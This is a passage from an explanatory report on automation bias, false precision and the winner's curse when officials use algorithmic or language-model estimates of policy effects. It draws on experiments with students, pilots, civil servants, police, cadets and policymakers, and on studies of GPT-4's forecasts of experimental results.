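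The aid still improved the students' overall performance, from 83.7 to 88.7 correct responses out of 100. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid was correct and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. Checking every instruction would have taken attention away from the moving target. A busy official may face the same trade-off, and skipping some checks could be reasonable if the model is usually right and the decisions are small. Skipping the check is harder to defend for one large decision when a trial report is already in the file.

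A further experiment, with 144 students, tested ways to reduce the errors. Half the sessions had one person and half had two, and the second person was told to help monitor the gauges while also doing arithmetic problems. Neither the extra person nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction affected either kind of error. Students who had learned about automation bias beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. A plausible reason is that people had no instruction to prompt them to check for those events.

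Professional pilots also made errors due to automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied how accountable pilots were for their performance on simulated flights, and found no significant effect. Regardless of group, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. It is unclear whether a sense of responsibility makes people careful or careful people feel more responsible. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, so an official's account of having checked an estimate may be similarly unreliable.

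### Teachers' scores from an algorithm and from consultants

Unlike pilots, officials rarely have a perfect gauge to consult. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, looked for automation bias in an administrative decision by asking Dutch participants to act as members of a school board. The board could keep only two of three teachers who had finished a trial year. The researchers had in mind Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithm's score despite a good reputation. Dutch school boards can include parents and other volunteers, so members of the public were realistic participants.

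Participants saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 for her likely future performance. The scores were 4, 6 and 8. The teacher with the 4 never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose between following the score and the personnel officer. Half were told that the score came from a machine-learning algorithm and half that it came from consultants. Both groups were told that it was 95 per cent accurate. Like a risk score, it was a prediction about a person, not an estimate of a policy's effect.

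If people defer to automation in particular, more of them should dismiss the teacher with the 4 when an algorithm produced it. The shares who did so were:

| Experiment | Participants | Algorithm's score | Consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Neither experiment with citizens found a significant difference between how often people followed the algorithm and how often they followed the consultants. The pooled rates are 11.1 per cent for the algorithm and 10.5 per cent for the consultants, with a confidence interval from about 2 points less deference to the algorithm to about 4 points more. The civil servants, who worked in national and local government, the police and other public bodies, followed the algorithm significantly less often than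 they followed the consultants. This is one of the few large experiments on people who work for the state.

### Why equal deference can hide over-reliance

These results show whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. The cockpit researchers had asked whether people check the advice they get, and equal deference to two sources doesn't answer that. Suppose officials move halfway towards both a consultant's estimate and a model's, giving each a weight of 0.5, when the right weight for each is only 0.2. An experiment that compares the two sources will find no difference, even though officials rely too much on both. And if the model were much more accurate than the consultant, equal weights would mean that officials relied on the model too little or on the consultant too much.

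About nine in ten participants in the school-board task overrode the score, whoever produced it, so extreme over-reliance on both sources is unlikely. They may even have relied on the score too little, since anyone who believed the 95 per cent figure had a strong reason to dismiss the teacher who scored 4. The strength of that reason depends on what "95 per cent accurate" means for a score from 1 to 10 and on how often the personnel officer is right. Participants had no information about either, so the task has no correct answer against which to measure their choices.

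Participants also had the contrary evidence in the same small table as the score. Skitka distinguishes between following a wrong instruction because one has not looked for other information and following it because one has seen that information but discounted it. The school-board task can detect only discounting, since participants did not have to search for the evidence. In a ministry, the contrary evidence may be on page 60 of an annex or in a trial report that nobody has attached to the briefing.

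Alon-Barkat and Busuioc themselves warn against ruling out automation bias in government. They suggest that pilots and doctors trust automation because they have used reliable systems for years, and that officials might defer to it more as they gain similar experience. But officials will seldom find out which estimates of policy effects were wrong, so after years of use they could come to trust even a poor model.

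### Scores that fit a stereotype

People may also show selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it agrees with their existing beliefs or stereotypes. For example, an official who already thinks that immigrants won't benefit from the training course might accept a model's estimate that it has a very small effect on them. When the same model gives an equally small estimate for local graduates, she might reasonably ask how many graduates were in the data, but she should have asked the same about immigrants.

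In their March 2020 experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this by changing a name. The teacher with the score of 4 had a typical Dutch surname for half the participants and the Moroccan surname El Amrani for the others. They repeated the test with the civil servants, and in both cases analysed only participants of Dutch descent. The table shows how many dismissed the teacher with the lowest score:

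| Participants | Source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| 792 citizens | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| 792 citizens | Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| 1,203 civil servants | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| 1,203 civil servants | Consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across both sources, 12.3 per cent of citizens dismissed the teacher when she had a Moroccan surname and 8.6 per cent when she had a Dutch one. If the surname had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance in the predicted direction about 4 per cent of the time, and in either direction about 8 per cent. The researchers had registered their prediction in advance and relied on the one-sided test, under which the result is just significant.

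They conclude that people follow both human and algorithmic advice selectively, but the evidence on algorithmic advice is weak. Nearly all of the gap in dismissals between the teacher with the Moroccan surname and the one with the Dutch surname came from participants who thought that consultants had produced the score. Among those who saw an algorithm's score, the gap was 1 percentage point: 22 of 189 people dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan surname, and 23 of 216 dismissed the one with the Dutch surname. The difference between the two sources could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that algorithms reduce selective adherence.

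Among civil servants the pattern reversed. They dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan surname less often, by 5.0 to 8.3 per cent, and the difference was significant in the stricter two-sided test. But a national scandal had occurred between the experiments. The Dutch tax authority had used a learning algorithm that included nationality among its inputs to select childcare benefit claims for staff to check by hand. The staff wrongly accused many families of fraud, often families with dual nationality, and demanded repayments that could reach tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the algorithm's selection and the officials' investigations had been discriminatory. The government resigned in January 2021, and the survey of civil servants began a few weeks later.

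Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants alert to discrimination and wary of algorithms. A third of the participants mentioned it when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent followed the consultants, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. This fits the explanation, but a smaller group also makes any difference harder to detect, and people who hadn't heard of such algorithms may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

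Civil servants may also have wanted to look unprejudiced, especially since a panel with links to the government had invited them to take part. Or their training may make them fairer than the public. No one ran the experiment on civil servants before the scandal, so the data can't separate these explanations. The scandal also shows that having officials check an algorithm's selections offers little protection if they share its bias.

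### Recommendations that fit an officer's own judgement

Officials' professional knowledge may determine which advice they accept. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers descriptions of a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two places to wait for them. It did not estimate what any police action would achieve. Officers trusted the system more when it agreed with their intuition, and they followed the recommendations they trusted. Selten and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports what one already thinks, rather than automation bias.

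However, a rational officer would also trust the system more when it agreed with her. Suppose her experience makes her 80 per cent sure that the offender will pass location A, and the system picks the right location 70 per cent of the time, with errors independent of hers. If the system also recommends A, she should be about 90 per cent sure that it is right. If it recommends B, she should think it has only a 37 per cent chance of being right, and go to A. To show that officers trusted disagreeing advice too little, the researchers would have needed to know how accurate both the officers and the system were, but the system was a mock-up with no track record.

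Whichever explanation is right, a system that officers follow only when they already agree with it won't change many decisions. In the ministry, an estimate of 8 points might similarly leave the official's choice of courses unchanged and only make her more confident in it. This would be harmless if she had chosen well, but it would make a poor choice harder for others to challenge.

Selten and colleagues also gave officers explanations of some recommendations, but the explanations had no effect on trust. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports a similar experiment with retired police officers and members of the public. Explanations that combined text and images increased the retired officers' trust in a crime-prediction system but didn't improve their decisions. A helpful explanation would make people trust the system more when it is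 right and less when it is wrong, and no format did that.

### Army cadets identifying aircraft

Professional training might teach people to make that distinction. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to compare the wings and tail of each pictured aircraft with a guide and decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people from a 2022 survey in nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

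In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right, where this error was impossible. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

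Kahn and colleagues report that participants rejected correct advice much more often than they followed wrong advice, with cadets rejecting it in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate algorithm aversion, the tendency to give an algorithm's output too little weight because it comes from an algorithm. The cadets' percentage covers 516 rounds, close to the 524 expected if every easier round with AI advice counted, including those where the advice confirmed the cadet's first answer. Since "following" meant switching answers, a cadet who was already right and kept her answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

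The advice was right about half the time, and cadets were right 77 per cent of the time during practice. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, about 200 of their 229 apparent rejections were really agreements. That leaves about 30 rejections of correct advice, against 20 cases of following wrong advice. For the public, who were right only 52 per cent of the time during practice, the same calculation gives about 300 rejections of correct advice, against 143 cases of following wrong advice. After this rough correction, rejecting correct advice is still the more common error in both groups, but by far less than the published percentages suggest.

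The public's practice score of 52 per cent also affects the comparison between the groups. With two possible answers, that is hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds per person give only a crude measure of skill.

The cadets' response to information about the adviser's quality was more encouraging. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still being tested. For the public the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The cadets seem to have given more weight to the adviser described as better tested, as officials should give more weight to a more precise estimate.

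The cadets' results are weak evidence that trained officials in a ministry would do equally well. A cadet can check the advice within seconds by comparing the aircraft's wings with the guide, but an official can't check an 8-point effect by looking at a trainee. The cadets made yes-or-no judgements after practice with immediate feedback, while the official has to decide how far to move towards a number and may never learn whether she was right. Cadets also study AI as part of their course, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI tools were more familiar. Finally, the experiment tested only errors of commission, not whether people miss something because the system didn't flag it.

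### How much expertise protects people

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did a task that matched their work. It counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing something unlike their usual job. The survey suggests that participants in many experiments had no incentive to examine the AI's recommendations properly.

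A count like this is crude because it treats small and large studies alike, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. It is also unclear which group officials belong to. A senior official may know a great deal about unemployment but very little about causal forests. She is an expert when she decides which towns need a training course, but closer to the online worker when she decides whether a model has adjusted for the right characteristics, although she has much more reason to care about the answer.

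Holding officials accountable may reduce automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias seems to vary with the task, the design of the system and how accountable the user is. But the pilots whom Mosier and Skitka's team made more accountable did no better, so requiring an official to sign off on an estimate might not be enough to make her check it.

### Wrong advice from language models

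The experiments so far all used a score, an alarm or a short recommendation, but a language model can also give several paragraphs of reasons for its number. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that such fluent explanations make the advice seem more credible than that of older automated systems. This is plausible, but it needs testing on the people concerned, because in the policing experiments explanations did not change serving officers' trust and increased retired officers' trust in only one format.

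Some testing on public employees has begun. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to food assistance in the United States, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. If an answer about benefits seems odd, a caseworker can look it up in the rules. An official who asks a chatbot what a training course will achieve can't check the forecast this way, so the trial is weak evidence of how she would respond to a wrong one.

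Researchers could try to distinguish automation bias from anchoring by giving analysts a forecast with a deliberate error and putting the evidence against it in a separate document. They could then record who opens the document and how far those who read it change their estimates. Analysts who never open it would be showing automation bias, and those who read it but stay too close to the forecast might be anchored.

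Such an experiment should also test whether officials notice weaknesses that the chatbot doesn't mention. For example, the chatbot might base its 8-point estimate on courses whose trainees had volunteered, without mentioning that volunteers are often the keenest jobseekers. An official who would have spotted the problem in a table of results may miss it in a confident paragraph, because she expects a system that explains so much to have mentioned any serious weakness. That would be an error of omission, like a student's failure to notice a gauge in the red because the aid had not reported it.

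## Why model estimates can look more certain than they are

An official who reads all the evidence and weighs it correctly can still rely too much on an estimate if its stated margin of error is too small. For an estimate of 8 points, a standard error of 1 justified funding the training course, but a standard error of 4 did not. If the briefing gives 1 when the typical error is 4, the official will fund a course she should have turned down.

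False precision means presenting an estimate as more certain than it is. A briefing can do this by giving an estimate of 8 with no margin of error, or by printing 8.3 when the data can't distinguish 8 from 5. It can also give a margin that covers only part of the error, which is harder to spot because giving a margin looks candid.

### What a confidence interval leaves out

An effect estimate can be wrong for several unrelated reasons, and an ordinary confidence interval allows for only one of them:

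| Source of error | Example for the training course | Does the usual interval cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Another draw of the lottery would have put different people on the course | Yes |
| Modelling assumptions | The keenest jobseekers signed up, and the records don't show keenness | No |
| Transfer to a new place or time | The trial took place in a city with many vacancies, and the ministry plans to run the course in a town with few | No |
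| Selection | The course is in the briefing because it had the highest estimate of ten | No |

A bigger dataset reduces sampling error, but not the errors that come from bad assumptions or from applying an estimate in a new place. Suppose a training course has an estimated effect of 8 points, with a standard error of 1. Suppose also that unrecorded differences between trainees and other jobseekers typically shift the estimate by 3 points, and that moving the course to a new region typically shifts its effect by 2. If these errors are independent, the typical total error is √(1 + 9 + 4), or about 3.7 points. With a hundred times as many people, the standard error falls to 0.1, but the total error falls only to 3.6. The reported interval narrows from 6–10 to 7.8–8.2, while an interval that allowed for all three errors would run from about 1 to 15 in both cases.

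In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, the economist Charles Manski (2018) distinguishes sampling error from identification problems, which remain no matter how large the sample is. He thinks identification problems are often the bigger difficulty. The distinction matters for machine learning because its estimates often come from very large sets of administrative records.

Charles Manski's *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) describes a study in which he and Daniel Nagin used Utah records to examine whether confining young offenders led to more or less reoffending than treating them outside an institution. The records showed each offender's sentence and whether they reoffended, but not how judges had chosen the sentences. If judges had chosen whichever sentence made reoffending least likely, the data suggested that confining everyone would increase reoffending. If they had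 confined only higher-risk offenders, the same data suggested that confining everyone would reduce it. An analyst who made only one of these assumptions could have reported a single estimate with a reasonably narrow confidence interval, and readers could not have told from it that the other assumption reversed the conclusion.

Manski uses the term "wishful extrapolation" for assuming, without good grounds, that a policy will have the same effect in a new setting as in a study. His main examples are drug trials. The volunteers may respond differently from other patients, and a trial that ends too soon to count heart attacks may measure blood pressure instead. A trial of the training course could mislead in the same ways if it enrolled volunteers and checked their employment after three months. Its results might also not hold for a larger programme. A few hundred trainees hardly affect a local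 job market, but the graduates of a national programme might compete with one another for the same vacancies.

### The demand for a single number

Manski calls exact predictions that rest on poorly supported assumptions "incredible certitude". He starts from the fact that conclusions depend on both data and assumptions. With the same data, an analyst who assumes more can conclude more, but the conclusion becomes less believable. An analyst willing to assume enough can therefore produce a single number.

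His main example is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates for the United States Congress how a bill would affect the federal budget. Its staff use conventional economic models, not machine learning, but their estimates, like the 8 points, are predictions of what a policy would change. In March 2010 the CBO wrote that President Obama's health-care legislation would reduce deficits by $138 billion between 2010 and 2019. It expressed no uncertainty about that figure in its 25-page letter, and newspapers largely reported it as fact. For the following decade, the CBO gave only a "broad range" in the same letter, between a quarter and a half of one per cent of national income.

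Manski points out that uncertainty can't begin only in the eleventh year, because doctors and insurers could change their behaviour soon after the law passed. He also cites the economist Alan Auerbach, who wrote that an honest analyst could often report twice or half the official estimate for a tax change. When the CBO assessed a bill to replace parts of the same law in 2017, it said that its estimates were uncertain but gave no range for the predicted saving of $337 billion.

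Analysts who give one number often say their clients want nothing else. In a story that Manski calls perhaps apocryphal, an economist offered President Lyndon Johnson a likely range for a forecast, and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." At a conference in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told Manski, "The client needs a point," meaning a single estimate.

Manski disputes the claim that policymakers can't cope with uncertainty. He points out that most people give sensible probabilities when surveys ask about events in their own lives, and he sees no reason why policymakers should be worse at it. He adds that psychologists have studied intolerance of uncertainty in an anxiety disorder that affects at most about 7 per cent of people during their lives. This second point is weak, because a minister can dislike or misread ranges without having a disorder. Experiments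 can test how officials respond to margins of error.

Relying on a single number saves effort and can be harmless. If the effect of the course almost certainly lies between 6 and 10 points and the course pays for itself at 4, the official loses nothing by treating the effect as 8. But Manski notes that someone who acts as if a number were certain has no reason to pay for further research or to divide the money between two options. The ministry official would then see no point in running a trial first, and skipping it could be her most expensive mistake.

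He accepts that some procedures need an agreed figure. The United States, for instance, distributes federal funds by state population, so it needs one number for each state. Even then, the office that supplies the number doesn't have to present it as free of error.

Uncertainty can also disappear after analysts have reported it. *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy* describes interviews about the Sheffield model, which British researchers used to estimate the effects of a minimum price for alcohol. Those responsible for communicating its results knew the danger of sounding too certain, but many interviewees thought the uncertainty had not come across in the policy debate. One academic said he didn't expect ministers to talk of "40 fewer deaths plus or minus 35", but wanted some acknowledgement that the figures came from a model. Publishing an interval may therefore achieve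 little if ministers repeat only the central estimate.

### Why the best-looking programme disappoints

Choosing among estimates can create false precision even if every estimate comes from a sound trial. Suppose a ministry has run trials of ten programmes. The true effect of each programme is to raise employment by 2 points, and each trial gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 3. The break-even point is 4, so none is worth funding. The ministry picks the programme with the highest estimate.

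The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winning estimate therefore averages 2 + 1.54 × 3, or about 6.6 points, although the programme's true effect is 2. An option chosen for its high estimate tends to have a smaller true effect than estimated, which is known as the winner's curse. The chance that at least one of the ten estimates exceeds 4 is about 95 per cent, so the ministry will nearly always find something that seems worth funding.

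The confidence interval doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't account for the programme being chosen for its high estimate. A 95 per cent interval misses the true effect one time in twenty for a programme picked in advance, but more than one time in five for the programme with the highest of the ten estimates. The exaggeration grows with the number of options. With a hundred such programmes, the highest estimate would average 9.5 points.

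Real programmes differ in effectiveness, so a high estimate usually reflects some merit as well as luck. If true effects average 2 points with a standard deviation of 2, the highest of ten estimates averages 7.5, while the true effect of that programme averages 3.7. Choosing it is still sensible, since a programme picked at random would average only 2, but budgeting for 7.5 is a mistake. An official who started from 2 and gave the estimate its correct weight, k = 4/13, would expect 3.7 and see that even this programme probably falls just short of paying for itself.

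### Gains calculated by the model that chose the policy

Using the same model to choose who gets a place on a training course and to estimate the resulting gain can overstate that gain. Suppose the course raises employment by 2 percentage points among both younger and older jobseekers, but a causal forest mistakenly estimates 5 points for the younger group and −1 for the older. The ministry therefore offers places only to younger jobseekers. If an analyst then uses the same forest to estimate the rule's effect, the result will be 5 points per trainee instead of 2, because the error that led the ministry to choose the younger group also inflates the estimate.

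Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, looked for this practice in papers published in *Management Science* between 2015 and 2024. They found 55 papers that fitted a model to past data, used it to choose a policy and reported how much better the new policy would be. All but two estimated the improvement from a model's predictions of what would have happened under the new policy. In 35 of those 53 papers, the predictions came from the same fitted model used to choose the policy. The others generally refitted the same type of model.

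Many of the papers gave no justification for this. Twenty-five cited the model's predictive accuracy, and 19 argued that the estimated gain was similar across different parts of the data. Nine reported confidence intervals, but none of those intervals accounted for the search that had produced the policy. The survey is only indirect evidence about governments, because most of the papers concerned pricing, healthcare or services. The problem is not limited to machine learning, since only five of the papers used it and most relied on simple statistical models.

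Choosing a policy with one half of the data and testing it with a model fitted to the other half works when the errors are pure chance, since the second half will have different errors. Bastani and colleagues show that this can fail when both models are wrong in the same way. To put their example in terms of training courses, suppose the effect of a course rises steadily with its length to 10 points at 19 weeks, then collapses to zero by 20 weeks. An analyst with unlimited data on courses of every length up to 20 weeks fits a straight line that starts at zero. The line has a typical error of only 1.3 points, but it predicts an effect of 9.75 points at 20 weeks. The ministry chooses 20 weeks, where the line is highest, and the course has no effect. A line fitted to the other half of the data would be identical, so the test would seem to confirm the predicted 9.75 points.

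Such a sudden collapse is unlikely, as they acknowledge. But real models use many characteristics, so many combinations of people and programmes are rare and have little data. A model can be badly wrong about these combinations without losing much accuracy overall, and a search for the best policy will tend to pick out the cases where the model overestimates the benefits.

More flexible methods, such as forests, can avoid the straight-line mistake. To avoid fitting noise, however, they pull uncertain estimates towards zero, which creates errors that recur from one sample to the next. Suppose an agency has sent nearly all refugees to town B and the rest to town A. Educated refugees find work more easily in both towns, but the data contain too few people in A to show it. The model may estimate that half of the benefit of education exists only in B. It will then recommend sending less educated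 refugees to A and predict a gain in employment, although where they go makes no difference. The same false gain would appear in other samples from the same records, so it would look reliable.

To see how large such errors could be in practice, Bastani and colleagues simulated the American refugee programme, using 43 locations and realistic data on the refugees. A refugee's chance of finding work depended partly on the person and partly on the place, but no place suited some kinds of people better than others. Every assignment that filled all the locations therefore gave the same expected employment. The standard method still estimated that its chosen assignment would raise employment by around 60 per cent. Published studies of real refugee programmes, using similar methods, had reported gains of 22 to 75 per cent.

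The method would have reported large gains whether or not the policy produced any. A more reliable check looks only at refugees who happened to be sent where the new policy would have sent them. With 43 locations, few refugees meet that condition, so the estimate avoids this problem but is imprecise. Bastani and colleagues note that one of the original research teams has since established gains using checks that don't depend on a model's predictions.

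### How well GPT-4 predicted experiments

Selection and bad assumptions can also make a language model's forecasts look too certain, so readers need to know how accurate the model has been on similar questions. The largest such record for survey experiments comes from the study by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, which *Nature* published in July 2026.

They collected 70 experiments that other researchers had registered in advance and run on nationally representative samples of Americans. The experiments had 119,330 participants and measured 469 effects. To get the simulated answers, they gave GPT-4, first released in 2023, the materials from each experiment and profiles of imaginary participants, including their age, education, ethnicity, sex and politics.

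The predictions correlated strongly with the effects found in the experiments, and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects, where 1 would mean that the predictions and results lay exactly on a straight line. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended, which suggests that GPT-4 did not do well merely by remembering published results. It was also high for predictions from several models that anyone can download.

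GPT-4 was less accurate about the sizes of the effects. It systematically overestimated them, by a factor of about two according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report on the study in the German newspaper taz. Human forecasters overestimated them too. One possible reason is that striking results are more likely to be published and discussed, so both people and models learn from results already inflated by the winner's curse. An official who distrusts the model and asks people instead may also get a number that is too high.

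The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions aimed at the same outcome. Across 606 effects, the correlations were lower than in the first set of experiments, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Megastudies are closer to a ministry's problem, since the ministry usually wants to know which of several schemes will do most for employment.

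Correlation can be lower among similar interventions even when the forecasts' errors are no larger, because similar interventions are harder to tell apart. Suppose forecasts equal the true effects plus random error, and their correlation with the true effects is 0.85. If the true effects were only a third as spread out and the errors stayed the same, the correlation would fall to about 0.47. An official choosing among ten similar courses therefore shouldn't expect the success rate that GPT-4 achieved across 70 very different experiments.

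### Good rankings and bad budgets

Correlation measures whether higher forecasts go with higher effects, and it ignores whether the forecasts are the right size. Doubling every forecast leaves it unchanged. The table shows four courses for which a model's forecasts are exactly twice the true effects, with a break-even point of 4:

| Course | Forecast | True effect | Decision based on the forecast | Correct decision |
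|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 points | 5 points | Fund | Fund |
| B | 7 points | 3.5 points | Fund | Do not fund |
| C | 5 points | 2.5 points | Fund | Do not fund |
| D | 2 points | 1 point | Do not fund | Do not fund |

The correlation is 1, and a ministry that could afford only one course would rightly choose A. But a ministry that funded every course estimated to be above the break-even point would waste money on B and C. To get 1,000 more people into work through A, it would also budget for 10,000 places when it needed 20,000.

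Halving the forecasts would solve the problem here, because every forecast is twice as high as it should be. If they were twice as high only on average, halving would leave some too high and others too low. A ministry that picks the highest forecast also faces the winner's curse, because forecasts with unusually large overestimates are more likely to rank first.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that realistic answers from simulated people do not guarantee a realistic estimate of an effect. Suppose 54 per cent of jobseekers would be in work without a course and 62 per cent with it, while a model's simulated jobseekers give 54 and 58 per cent. Both simulated figures look plausible, since the first is correct and the second is only 4 points too low. But the predicted effect is 4 points, half the true 8, because an error that is small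 relative to an employment rate can be large relative to the difference between two rates.

### Field experiments, interactions and later models

A field experiment, unlike a survey experiment, measures what people do in ordinary life. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test in which GPT-4 had to choose the outcome of each of 319 published field experiments in economics and other social sciences. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, but did worse on studies of gender and of countries outside the West. Choosing the right outcome is easier than predicting the size of the effect. A model could correctly choose "the course raises employment" without helping an official who needs to know whether the effect is above 4 points.

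Predicting who benefits from a policy seems harder for a model than predicting whether the policy works. *The AI interviewer* cites a study that used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. The model reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where an effect depends on another condition or on the kind of person. It also distorted the sizes of the effects. Whether the course helps the long-term unemployed more than other jobseekers is a question about an interaction, so a ministry should trust the model's answer less than its forecast of the average effect.

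GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may do better. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models further on people's responses in past experiments to improve the models' predictions. Vivalt's direct forecasts of economists' results are a more useful guide to the ministry's question. Her newest model had a median miss of about 2.6 points. That would be small for a course with an effect of 20 points, but it could easily reverse the decision on a course with an estimated effect of 5 points and a break-even point of 4.

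Past misses also show how wide a model's stated range should be. A median miss of 2.6 points means that half of the results fall within 2.6 points of the forecast. If the misses follow a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation is about 3.9 points, and an 80 per cent range has to extend about 5 points either side of the forecast, or from 3 to 13 for a forecast of 8. If a model gave 6 to 10 as its 80 per cent range, that range would contain the study's result only about 39 per cent of the time. The official could get a much narrower or wider range by asking the model for more confidence or more caution, but only a comparison with past results can show how wide it should be.

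Forecasters call a set of ranges well calibrated when the ranges contain the result as often as they should. Anyone with Vivalt's forecasts and the finished studies can check this by counting the results that fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles, which should be about 80 in every 100. Ranges can pass this check overall and still be poor for particular subjects. If a model's errors are larger for programmes outside the West, ranges of the same width everywhere could be too wide for American courses and too narrow for Kenyan ones, and still contain 80 per cent of all results.

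## How policymakers read effect sizes and margins of error

Well-calibrated ranges only help officials who use them. A reader who moves their belief halfway towards every estimate will treat an 8 with a range from 6 to 10 the same as an 8 with a range from 0 to 16. Several research teams have tested whether officials do this by showing them the results of programme evaluations, some real and some invented. None of the teams used an estimate from a machine-learning model.

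### Recording beliefs before and after a study

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville surveyed 400 people with links to the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, which lend to governments for development projects. They recruited many of them at workshops where officials and researchers plan evaluations together. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers or "policy practitioners", mostly operational staff at the two banks and at aid agencies.

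One question was about a hypothetical programme that pays families if their children go to school. Participants estimated how many percentage points it would add to an enrolment rate of 90 per cent. They used sliders to spread probability over bins, each covering a small range of effects between −5 and 10 points. For example, a participant might put 20 per cent on an effect of 1 point, 60 per cent on 2 and 20 per cent on 3. This records both her best guess and her uncertainty, which are both needed to calculate k.

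The researchers then showed each participant two invented results, described as replications of the same programme. A person whose best guess was 2 saw either 1 and 4 or 0 and 3. These pairs average 2.5 and 1.5, so the good news and the bad news were equally far from the guess. The researchers randomly showed the results with no confidence intervals or with intervals of 2 or 3 points either side. Participants then filled in the bins again. Vivalt and Coville used the two sets of answers to calculate how much weight each person had given the evidence. They compared this with the weight that someone with the same prior would give it by following Bayes' rule.

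Policymakers started out expecting larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they said they knew less about the programmes. Their expectations weren't obviously too high. Their best guesses had a similar distribution to real estimates of how much such payments raise enrolment, which averaged 4.4 points, counting only those between 0 and 10.

Their certainty is more worrying, because people who are more confident in their priors change their estimates less in response to new evidence. Suppose the ministry official held her guess of 2 points for the training course with a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2. Her weight on the precise estimate of 8 would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, and she would move to 5 instead of 6.8. She would be following Bayes' rule, but if she had no good reason to be so sure, she would still learn too slowly. Comparing her with a Bayesian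 wouldn't reveal this problem, because the comparison takes her prior as given.

### Good news and wide intervals

Vivalt and Coville tested for two biases. The first, asymmetric optimism, is changing one's beliefs more after good news than after equally surprising bad news. The second, variance neglect, is responding too little to differences in how precise estimates are.

The study found fairly good evidence of asymmetric optimism, meaning that participants gave more weight to good news than to bad news. The odds that a participant gave the evidence a weight above 0.5 were about twice as high after good news. The average weight was 0.17 higher after good news when the analysis included weights from −0.5 to 1.5. When it included only weights from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.08 and no longer statistically significant.

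The choice of range matters because the answers were noisy, and only 55 per cent of the weights fell between 0 and 1. One likely reason is that the new evidence was, on average, only half a point from the participant's stated guess. At that distance, if she accidentally moved her sliders by a quarter of a point, her calculated weight would change by 0.5.

Some of the asymmetry could also be sensible. Few participants thought that the programmes might reduce enrolment. Someone who rules out harm but thinks a very large benefit is possible has more room to revise her estimate up than down, so under Bayes' rule she would update more on good news. Vivalt and Coville checked for such lopsided priors and found few, but most people used five bins or fewer, which gives a test little data.

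The evidence of variance neglect is weaker. Relative to a Bayesian, participants who saw the wider intervals gave the evidence about 0.12 more weight than those who saw the narrower ones, but this difference was significant in only one of three tests. Of the other two tests, one found a difference in the same direction and one in the opposite direction, neither significant. The effect may have been hard to detect because the intervals were so similar, at plus or minus 2 and 3 points. In a separate sample of online workers, all three tests found significant variance neglect, and Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference between those workers and the policymakers.

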